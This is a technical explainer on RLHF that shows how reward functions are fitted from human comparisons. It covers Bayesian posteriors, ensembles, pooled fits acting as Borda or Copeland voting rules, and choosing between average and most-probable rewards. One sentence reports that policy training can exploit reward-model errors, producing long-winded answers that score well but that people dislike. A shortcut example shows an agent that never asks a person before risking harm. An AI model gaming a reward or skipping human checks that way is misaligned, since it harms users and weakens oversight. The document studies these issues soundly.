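# Choosing a single reward function when human raters are uncertain and disagree

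## How a reward function is learned from human judgments, and why many candidates remain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgments of its output. People compare pairs of responses. Developers then fit a reward function, a rule that gives every response a number, to these comparisons and train the language model further until its responses tend to get high numbers. They use RLHF for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer directly instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that such checks usually capture a narrow notion of quality, and they regard the two kinds of training as complements.

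RLHF usually ends with one reward function, although many reward functions fit any given set of human comparisons. Some of this ambiguity comes from having too few comparisons and from people answering inconsistently, and some comes from people wanting different things. Either a person or a software default determines how to get from these candidates to the single number that training requires, and different methods produce different systems.

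### From comparisons to a reward

Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text, and first train it on example answers written by people. Good examples are expensive, though, and for many qualities there is no single correct answer to write. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so raters see a prompt with two answers and pick one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and are worth checking. The user preferred the second answer, and that preference is one data point.

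Turning such choices into numbers takes an assumption about how reward shows up in choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

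The probability that a rater picks one response over another depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards. If the gap is 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. The probability of picking the response with the higher reward is 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2, and more than 99% for a gap of 5.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains where the formula comes from. The rater has a fixed value for each response but perceives it with a random error, and picks whichever response looks better then. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, the result is exactly the logistic curve. These errors are response noise, meaning variation in a rater's answers that does not reflect what the rater values.

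Noise in raters' choices makes it possible to estimate how strongly they prefer one response to another. People sometimes choose the worse response, and they do so more often when the gap in reward is small, so the frequency of these choices indicates the size of the gap. A rater who never wavered would reveal only an order of preference. However, the noise also depends on how careful the rater is. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a common extension in which a rationality coefficient multiplies the gap. The coefficient is large for a careful rater and close to zero for one who guesses. Comparisons alone determine only the product of the coefficient and the gap, so a careful rater with a mild preference and a careless rater with a strong one can leave identical records. The basic formula sets the coefficient to 1 for everyone.

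Fitting the reward means choosing the function that makes the observed choices most probable. This function maximises the sum of $\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all records, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one that lost. In practice, $r$ is a language model whose text-producing output layer has been replaced by one that produces a single number. That number can be a weighted sum of the features the network computes from the prompt and response (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B). If the features stay fixed and only the weights change, fitting the reward is a logistic regression on differences between feature vectors.

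The formula contains a single reward function $r$ and no variable for the rater. Developers typically drop the raters' identities and fit one reward function to everyone's pooled comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a shared truth. Where the raters really do disagree, the fit amounts to an implicit voting rule.

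The formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any predicted choice. Comparisons therefore determine each rater's reward only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts and between raters. This constant is the rater's zero point. If a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with a gap of 3, the rewards may be 3 and 0, 0 and −3, or 53 and 50, and more comparisons between responses to that prompt cannot determine which.

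### From a reward to behaviour

Next comes the language model itself. In this setting it is a policy: for each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response. Training could simply push the policy toward whatever scores highest, but the reward model makes mistakes, and an unrestrained search will find them. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, long-winded and stylistically exaggerated answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

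$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, taken over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that the old one rarely gave. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

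This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The new policy is the old one with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

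Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, and their rewards differ by 1. At $\beta=1$, the higher-reward response ends up with 73% of their combined probability. At $\beta=0.1$, the ratio between them is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. (Some papers, including the survey by Halpern and colleagues, write $\beta$ for the inverse of this coefficient.) A modest difference in reward can therefore determine almost entirely which response the model gives, and a small error in the reward model can have a large effect on behaviour. The choice of zero point doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies every term by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ cancels.

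In practice, developers approximate this solution in several ways, all of which rely on a single reward value for each response. Proximal policy optimisation, the standard algorithm in the early large systems, updates the policy in many small steps using sampled responses. Direct preference optimisation fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It inverts the formula and treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, so the policy still contains one implicit reward function. Best-of-$N$ sampling involves no further training. The system draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score.

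### A distribution over candidates

The idea of keeping many candidate rewards is older than language models. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to infer what an expert is after by watching the expert act. They drew a toy world of four states in which at least three different reward functions, each with its prize in a different state, would explain the same behaviour. A typical problem of this kind, they argued, holds too little information for one answer, so the learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions. The recipe is Bayes' theorem, and it carries over directly to comparisons:

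$$P(r\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;P(\text{data}\mid r)\,P(r).$$

Here $P(r)$ is the prior, the probability of a candidate before any data, and $P(\text{data}\mid r)$ is the probability of the observed choices given that candidate. Under Bradley-Terry, $P(\text{data}\mid r)$ is a product of $\sigma$ terms. The result is the posterior, the probability of the candidate given the data.

For example, suppose ten raters compare $a$ with $b$, and seven choose $a$. Suppose also that there are only three candidate reward functions, with reward gaps of 0, 1 and 2 in favour of $a$, and that all three are equally probable before the comparison. Afterwards their probabilities are about 0.25, 0.56 and 0.18. A gap of 1 is the most probable, but it is far from certain. If instead a hundred raters answer and seventy choose $a$, the gap of 1 has a probability above 99.9%.

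More data will not always narrow the set of candidates in this way. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of a given type. They consider the remaining ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Ambiguity about the zero point of a single rater's reward is harmless when training a policy on that reward, but it may matter for a rule that compares one rater's score with another's.

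Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a reward model with billions of parameters. One way to approximate it is to sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the sampler proposes a small change to the current reward function and accepts or rejects it according to how much more or less probable the new candidate is. Over time, it visits candidates in proportion to their posterior probability. In Ramachandran and Amir's setting, a step could require finding the best behaviour under the proposed reward, which is slow. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoided this by using comparisons between demonstrations, since checking a candidate against a comparison takes only two sums. They also froze every layer of the network except the last. With both changes, they could generate 100,000 samples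 for Atari games in five minutes on a laptop.

The more common approach with language models is to train a reward ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting weights and sometimes in the portion of the data they train on. The models should agree where the comparisons determine the reward. Elsewhere their scores vary with their starting weights, and researchers use the spread as an estimate of uncertainty. To save computation, the models often share one large network, and only small separate heads or add-on layers are trained for each. The estimate is crude because ensembles usually have only three to ten members. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, calculate that with five members the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. Still, an ordinary reward model gives only a single score, with no measure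 of uncertainty.

A Bayesian last layer gets by with one model. It keeps the network's features $z$ fixed and approximates the posterior over the final weights by a bell curve centred on the best fit. The variance of a response's reward is then $z^\top H^{-1}z$, where

$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,d_i d_i^\top,$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$, $\lambda$ comes from the prior, and $w_i$ is larger when the model assigns the two responses similar rewards. Each comparison adds information along the direction $d_i$. If a response's features point in a direction in which no compared pair differs, its reward keeps the wide variance of the prior.

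It is not settled which approximation to trust. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared four of them on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The Bayesian last layer scored best in most settings, but an ensemble of small heads did better on one dataset. The underlying model's size and whether it had already been trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method. The paper also points out a problem with measuring uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble's scores. Because adding a constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged, two ensemble members can agree on every comparison while one scores everything 5 points higher. The spread is then large even though the members don't disagree about any comparison, unless training includes a term that pulls the scores toward zero.

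### What more data can settle

Candidate rewards can differ for three reasons, which are easy to confuse because all three appear as disagreement in the same records.

Estimation uncertainty comes from having limited data. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the error. However, it shrinks mainly for responses like those that were compared. Liu and colleagues stress that a policy in training drifts toward responses that were rare or absent in the original data. Uncertainty about those responses can remain large even after the average error has become small.

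More data removes the effect of response noise on the estimate, even though individual answers stay just as noisy. With enough answers, we can establish that a rater picks $a$ 73% of the time, which is enough to recover a reward gap of 1 under Bradley-Terry.

Value conflict is a stable difference between raters in what they want. More data measures it more precisely but does not remove it. In the earlier example, seventy of a hundred raters chose $a$. They might all share a mild preference for $a$ and answer inconsistently, or seventy might always choose $a$ and thirty always choose $b$. With one answer per rater and no record of who gave it, the data are the same in both cases. The posterior, which assumes a single shared reward, is therefore also the same, and just as narrow. So a confident reward model, or an ensemble whose models closely agree, is not evidence that the raters agree. Distinguishing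 the two cases requires richer data or further assumptions.

Machine learning researchers usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not. This distinction puts value conflict in the same category as slips of attention. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use a broader term, hidden context, for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, including both passing lapses and lasting interests. They trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response, and they note that this distribution, unlike the spread of a posterior, need not collapse to a point even with infinite data. However, the distribution does not reveal whether the remaining spread is noise or conflict. The difference matters because noise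 should be averaged away, while a conflict requires a decision about whose interests count and by how much.

### The grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college admissions assistant. A company trains the assistant on feedback from its customers, 80% of whom are well off. One question is whether the assistant should mention a grant for students from poor families. Well-off students find this information a small nuisance, but it may determine whether poor students can afford to go. The 80% figure comes from the original paper, while the rewards used here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and the choices easy to compare.

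| Users | Share | Reward if the assistant mentions the grant | Reward if it omits the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well off | 80% | −1 | 0 |
| Poor | 20% | 10 | 0 |

The assistant does not know which kind of student it is talking to, so it must use one reward for both. The zeros in the last column are a convention, since poor students would make the same comparisons if mentioning were worth 0 to them and omitting it were worth −10. Treating 10 as ten times as much as 1 also assumes that a point of reward means the same thing for both groups, which their comparisons cannot establish.

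The same table, with the same numbers, could describe a different situation. Suppose all students are alike, but the company has too little data to know what they want. It gives an 80% probability to the first row being true of everyone and 20% to the second. One row is then wrong, and more feedback would show which. Researchers designed conservative rules, which mark a response down when the candidate rewards disagree about it, for this kind of doubt. In the original case, each row is true of some students, so no amount of feedback will rule out either. Should the assistant mention the grant, and should the answer depend on which situation the company is in?

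## What one reward fitted to pooled ratings measures

The usual training method settles the grant question without anyone deciding it. Suppose the company collects comparisons from its students, drops their names and fits one Bradley-Terry reward. A well-off student, for whom mentioning the grant is worse by 1, picks the answer that omits it 73% of the time. A poor student, for whom mentioning it is better by 10, almost never does. The share of all comparisons that favour omission is

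$$0.8\,\sigma(1)+0.2\,\sigma(-10)\approx 0.585.$$

The pooled reward is $\log(0.585/0.415)\approx 0.34$ higher for omitting the grant than for mentioning it, because that gap predicts the 58.5% share. But the students' average reward is $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 10=1.2$ higher for mentioning it. Training magnifies the error so that, with $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained assistant omits the grant about 31 times as often as it mentions it.

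This would not change if the poor students' need were greater. They already choose the grant answer nearly every time, so raising its value to them from 10 to 10,000 barely changes the comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example, in which 70% of users mildly prefer an option and 30% strongly oppose it. The pooled fit gives the option the higher reward however much the 30% stand to lose.

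The result could change with how carefully the students answer, even if what they want stays the same. If they all answered half as consistently, which has the same effect as halving every gap, only 49.9% of comparisons would favour omission and the pooled reward would very slightly prefer mentioning the grant. If nobody ever made a mistake, 80% would favour omission and the pooled gap would be 1.39.

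### The Borda score

With only two responses, the pooled fit follows the majority of comparisons. With more, it follows a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. In a Borda election, a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. To apply this to a prompt, let $D$ be the distribution from which developers draw the responses that raters compare, and let $P(y\succ y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. The Borda score of a response is its average chance of winning:

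$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each response any number, independently of the others. Then the pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses exactly by their Borda scores. The proof, as Halpern and colleagues present it, takes only a few lines. The fit minimises

$$L(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\log\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big].$$

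The derivative of this loss with respect to the reward of one response $y$ is

$$D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum $r^*$ the derivative is zero for every response in the pool, which means that

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(z))\big].$$

Let $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t-r^*(z))]$. Then $B(y)=f(r^*(y))$ for every response $y$. Since $f$ is strictly increasing, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

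The fitted reward reproduces how often each response wins overall, though not necessarily how often it wins against a particular rival. Ernst Zermelo derived the key equation in 1929 for scoring tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation, which doesn't train a separate reward model, orders responses the same way.

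Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that, if raters answer without noise, a response's Borda score is its percentile among all responses in the pool, averaged over raters. This percentile ignores how strongly a rater prefers a response, so one that would change someone's life scores no higher with that person than one that is merely their favourite. With Bradley-Terry noise, the score reflects strength of preference to some extent, but the effect levels off quickly. Increasing the utility gap between two responses from 1 to 3 raises the chance that a rater chooses the better one from 73% to 95%, and any further increase can add at most five percentage points.

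Aouad and colleagues describe the same levelling-off in terms of influence. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights that vary by rater, and that the feature differences between compared responses follow a bell curve. The pooled weights are then proportional to an average of the raters' weights in which people with firmer preferences count for less. Each rater counts in proportion to their average $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that they pick the first response of a pair. This product is 0.25 when the rater is indifferent and about 0.00005 when their rewards for the two responses differ by 10.

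An example from Shirali and colleagues shows what this can do to a middling response. Three equally large groups rate summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Long and short summaries tie for the highest average, but medium has the highest Borda score. Groups A and C mildly prefer medium summaries to short ones, while group B strongly prefers short. Groups B and C mildly prefer medium to long, while group A strongly prefers long. When raters answer with Bradley-Terry noise, medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each rival, a reward gap of about 0.013. If raters always chose the summary they preferred, medium would win two thirds of those comparisons and the gap would be 0.69.

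### When pooling does recover the average

A reward fitted to pooled ratings can still rank responses by their average reward across raters. Each rater's reward for a response is that average plus a deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fit gives this ranking if the deviations are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. The distribution must also meet a mild condition, which normal and uniform distributions do. A response with a higher average is then more likely to beat any given rival than a response with a lower average is, so its Borda score is also higher.

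Brief lapses of attention may well fit this description, but value conflict usually does not. In the grant example, the rewards for mentioning deviate from their average by −2.2 for well-off students and +8.8 for poor ones, while the rewards for omitting do not deviate. Deviations are also rarely independent, because someone who dislikes long answers dislikes most of them.

The pooled fit can fail even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three responses. The first is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, the second is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities agree with this order, since 60% of raters prefer the first response to each of the others and 90% prefer the second to the third. But the 90% margin raises the second response's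 Borda score to 0.60, above the first response's 0.57.

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy for cases like this one, called the sign estimator. It selects the reward that agrees with the most individual comparisons, regardless of how lopsided each comparison is. It recovers the average ranking if the deviations are symmetric, meaning that every pattern of deviations is as common as its mirror image, whereas the ordinary pooled fit can still be wrong under that condition. In a test with simulated personas calibrated to real people, which did not assume symmetry, the sign estimator cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help the poor students, because their deviations have no mirror image among the well-off and most comparisons favour omission.

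### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

The company cannot detect the problem from its pooled records, because a mild preference that everyone shares can produce the same records as a conflict. If every student preferred omission by 0.34, as the pooled fit implies, omission would also win 58.5% of comparisons, but the average reward would then favour it too. Any method that uses only the comparisons must rank the two responses the same way for both populations, so it must be wrong for one. The pooled fit is wrong for the population that disagrees.

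Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result with raters who always choose the response they value more. Every rater values response $a$ at 0. In the first case, half the raters value response $b$ at 3 and half at −1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3. The average reward of $b$ is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but the raters split evenly between $a$ and $b$ in both, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the two cases.

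Noise in raters' choices carries some information about the strength of their preferences. Shirali and colleagues show that this is not enough in general to recover the ranking by average reward, even with many responses to compare. Their result holds for any noise model in which the choice probability varies continuously with the reward gap. They take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by 100, and add indifferent people until the original raters make up 1% of the total. The average reward of every response stays the same, but 99% of the answers are now coin tosses. In the grant example, the share favouring omission falls from 58.5% to 50.3%. With larger multipliers, the comparisons from every population approach an even split, whatever its average ranking. A method that uses a fixed number of comparisons therefore can't recover all these rankings, because the data look the same.

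This result concerns anonymous records. Keeping track of which answers came from the same person adds information, even if the person's name remains unknown.

### Dependence on which responses raters compare

A response's Borda score depends on $D$, the distribution of responses in the comparison pool, but its average reward does not. A change in how developers sample responses can therefore reverse the ranking of two responses even if no rater has changed their mind. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size.

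| Response | Group A | Group B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When raters compare the first two responses directly, the first wins 49.8% of the time. The first wins 57% of its comparisons with the third response, while the second wins 52%. If developers draw the first two equally often and the third 2% of the time, the second response has the higher Borda score. If they draw the third 4% of the time, the first does. How often they draw the third response, which has the lowest average, therefore determines which of the other two ranks higher. More data drawn in the same proportions would only reduce the uncertainty in that ranking.

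Developers usually get these responses by sampling from a language model, which tends to phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose the pool holds 49 versions of the first response, 49 of the second and two of the third. Adding two more paraphrases of the third reverses the order of the first two. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. Their alternative gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Halpern and colleagues note that someone must then choose how to measure closeness.

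Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test whether this happens with real opinions. For one question, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided respondents into Republican-leaning (45%), Democratic-leaning (48%) and neither (7%), and inferred each group's reward for an answer from how often its members chose it. When all answers were sampled equally, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely", the Republican group's first choice, had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

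The researchers chose that question because it illustrates the problem. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, they could change the Borda ranking for 306 (20%) and the top answer for 136 by altering the sampling. For half of the 306, they needed to move less than 23% of the sampling probability. They report that the Borda and average rankings agreed on most questions, possibly because the groups often answered alike. A weakness of the method is that it treats the Republican-leaning respondents as one group with one reward, which turns their disagreements with each other into noise. The pooled fit makes the same simplification for the whole population.

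A test with a language model also suggests a moderate effect. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public dataset of chatbot responses as if three equal groups had rated it, one preferring long texts, one short and one in between. A pooled reward model agreed with the groups' average on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three groups agreed on, which in theory recovers the average, raised agreement to 93.9%. But these groups differed only over length, and these percentages count every mistake equally, however much it harms the people affected.

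### Majority labels and shared weights

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward function is fitted to the actual split of opinion and can assign any score to each response. In common practice, neither assumption holds.

Developers often collect several judgments of the same pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's answers as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to these labels produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. This follows from the definition of the Borda score, because majority labels make every $P(y\succ y')$ either 0 or 1, so a response's average chance of winning equals the share of rivals it beats.

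The two rules can pick different winners. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins under the Borda rule, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. Blue wins under the Copeland rule, because three of the five people prefer it to both red and green. A developer who replaces individual answers with majority labels, perhaps only to clean the data, therefore changes the winner from red to blue. Majority labels also remove what little the comparisons revealed about strength of preference. In the grant example, 58.5% in favour of omission becomes 100%, and the reward gap grows until something else in the training procedure stops it.

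The other departure arises because a real reward model must score responses it has never seen. It therefore uses the same weights for all responses, and a change that improves the fit for one comparison can worsen it for another. In an invented example, the reward is a weighted sum of a response's formality and accuracy. All raters slightly prefer more accurate responses. They care more about formality, which three quarters of them like and one quarter dislike. They compare three pairs of responses and always choose the one they prefer.

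| Pair | First response relative to the second | Answers | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formality +1, accuracy −1 | 100 | 75% |
| 2 | Formality +3, accuracy +1 | 100 | 75% |
| 3 | Equally formal, accuracy +1 | 20 | 100% |

The best Bradley-Terry fit gives formality a weight of 0.49 and accuracy a weight of −0.21. It therefore ranks the less accurate response higher in the third pair, although every rater preferred the more accurate one. Accuracy gets a negative weight because the difference in formality is three times as large in the second pair as in the first, yet the same 75% prefer the more formal response, and no positive weight on accuracy can fit both results. The twenty unanimous answers on the third pair are too few to correct this. Weights of 1 for formality and 0.1 for accuracy would have put the majority's choice first in all three pairs, but the weights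 are fitted to the percentages as well as the order.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that such reversals can occur even when the learner sees every rater's choice on every pair, so they do not require uneven numbers of answers. Their theorem covers Bradley-Terry and a broad family of other loss functions, for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Majority labels do not solve the problem, because every rule that fits such a linear reward using only majority preferences also fails in some cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with six responses. A linear reward could have reproduced the majority's ranking of all six, but the fitted reward reversed a pair on which every rater agreed.

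These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how often trained models run into them. Developers often train the features along with the final weights, which gives the model more freedom than the linear theorem allows. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the failure to richer reward models. The problem disappears if each response's reward can be set independently. A response that everyone prefers to another wins their direct comparison and does at least as well against every other response, so its Borda score is higher.

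### The case for Borda

Borda has advantages as a way to combine preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring options that are broadly acceptable. In the colour example, red is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. Similarly, nobody thinks the medium summary is terrible. For an assistant that must give the same kind of answer to millions of people, a response that few would object to may be preferable to one that a narrow majority loves.

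The limit on strong preferences can also be a protection, because an average lets a small group outweigh everyone else if its rewards are large enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who use the grant example to show the limit's harm, also say that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An average also requires a point of reward to mean the same for each group, an assumption the Borda score does not need. The Borda score also suits the data that developers have. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, among voting rules that award points according to a response's place in each rater's ranking, Borda is the only one whose ranking can be worked out from the share of raters who prefer each response in each pair.

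Critics usually object that broad acceptability favours bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists blandness and the loss of rare but important preferences among the expected effects on RLHF. Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the three people who prefer blue pretend to like red least, red falls to 4 points, green rises to 5 and blue wins with 6.

Borda cannot select a compromise in the grant example because the company's pool contains only two answers. Suppose the pool also contained an answer that mentions the grant in one short line, worth −0.1 to well-off students and 9 to poor ones. About 58% of comparisons would favour this answer over omission and 62% would favour it over the full mention, so the pooled reward would rank it first. It would beat omission because well-off students, who hardly mind a single line, would choose between the two almost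 at random, while poor students would choose the short mention nearly every time. If well-off students always chose the answer they preferred, they would choose omission every time, and their 80% majority would again decide the result.

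## Taking the average or the most probable candidate

Instead of fitting one pooled reward, a developer can keep a posterior over candidate reward functions, or an ensemble that approximates it, but will still need a single score for each response. The two simplest ways to get one are to average the candidates' scores, weighted by probability, and to use only the most probable candidate.

### Why one average reward is enough

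Suppose the developer wants the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the reward a policy collects on average and the expectation is taken over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the average reward function under the posterior also has the highest expected return, so the developer can avoid the infeasible task of checking every policy against every candidate.

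The proof rests on one fact, that return is linear in reward. Under a candidate $r$, the return of policy $\pi$ on prompt $x$ is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights are the policy's own probabilities, which do not depend on $r$. If $\bar r$ is the average of the candidates, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\Big]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[r(x,y)\big]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\bar r(x,y).$$

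Every policy's expected return therefore equals its return under $\bar r$, so the same policy maximises both. This still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty does not contain the reward. A developer with five reward models can average their scores for each response and train as usual.

Ramachandran and Amir worked with agents that take many actions in sequence. The return from each starting state is then $(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$, where $R$ lists the reward of every state, $T^\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The matrix depends on the policy but not on the reward, so a policy's expected return over the candidate rewards equals its return under their average. The policy that is best for the average reward therefore has the highest expected return. It also has the lowest expected regret, because the best achievable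 return under each candidate doesn't depend on which policy is chosen.

### Where the average stops being enough

The equivalence fails for objectives that are not linear in the return. A developer might want to maximise the chance that the return is above zero, or to improve the worst tenth of cases. Both goals depend on how far the candidates spread around their average, and $\bar r$ does not contain that information. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object to both the average and the most probable reward because they ignore this spread. They argue that ignoring it may be acceptable for a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern, but not for a car that meets an unfamiliar object in the road. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem is also too broad. They state it for several ways of combining the losses from different starting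 states, but the proof covers only their sum. The root of the summed squares, for instance, is nonlinear.

The equivalence also fails when the agent can learn more about the reward before it acts. Suppose an agent could take a shortcut. Under candidates that hold 90% of the probability, the shortcut saves time and is worth +1. Under the rest it destroys something people care about and is worth −20. Not taking it is worth 0. The average for the shortcut is

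$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-20)=-1.1,$$

so an agent that must decide now should leave it alone. If the agent can first ask a person, at a cost of 0.1, it can take the shortcut only when the answer is favourable and expect $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0-0.1=0.8$. But an agent that maximises $\bar r$ will never ask, because under $\bar r$ the shortcut is worth −1.1 whatever the answer, and asking only costs 0.1. The proof breaks because the agent's actions now depend on the answer and so on which candidate is right, which means that the weights in the sum are no longer the same for every candidate.

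Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, add that such an agent should avoid closing off options before it knows more. But it cannot postpone everything. For example, a household robot should be able to bake a cake without first learning how its owner likes the walls painted.

### The most probable candidate

Keeping only the most probable candidate gives the shortcut a score of +1, so the agent takes it. The −20 has no effect, and neither would a score of −20,000.

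Ordinary reward models already select the most probable candidate, at least approximately. Developers often train them to minimise the sum of the fitting error and a penalty on large weights. The penalty is equivalent to assuming a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, so the weights that minimise the sum are the most probable candidate. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) showed that several earlier algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour also select the most probable reward under some prior and measure of fit.

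The two rules often give nearly the same result. In the earlier example with ten raters, the most probable gap is 1 and the average is 0.93. The rules diverge when the stakes are high under an improbable candidate, as with the shortcut, or when the posterior has several separate peaks. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the average partly because they expected several peaks.

Choi and Kim argue for choosing the most probable reward. Their example has five states in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action usually moves right, and the other returns to the left end. An expert always tries to move right, and the learner sees the correct action for every state. The most probable reward leads to the expert's behaviour, but the average reward makes it optimal to stay at the left end once there. They say this happens because the average includes infinitely many rewards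 that conflict with what the expert did.

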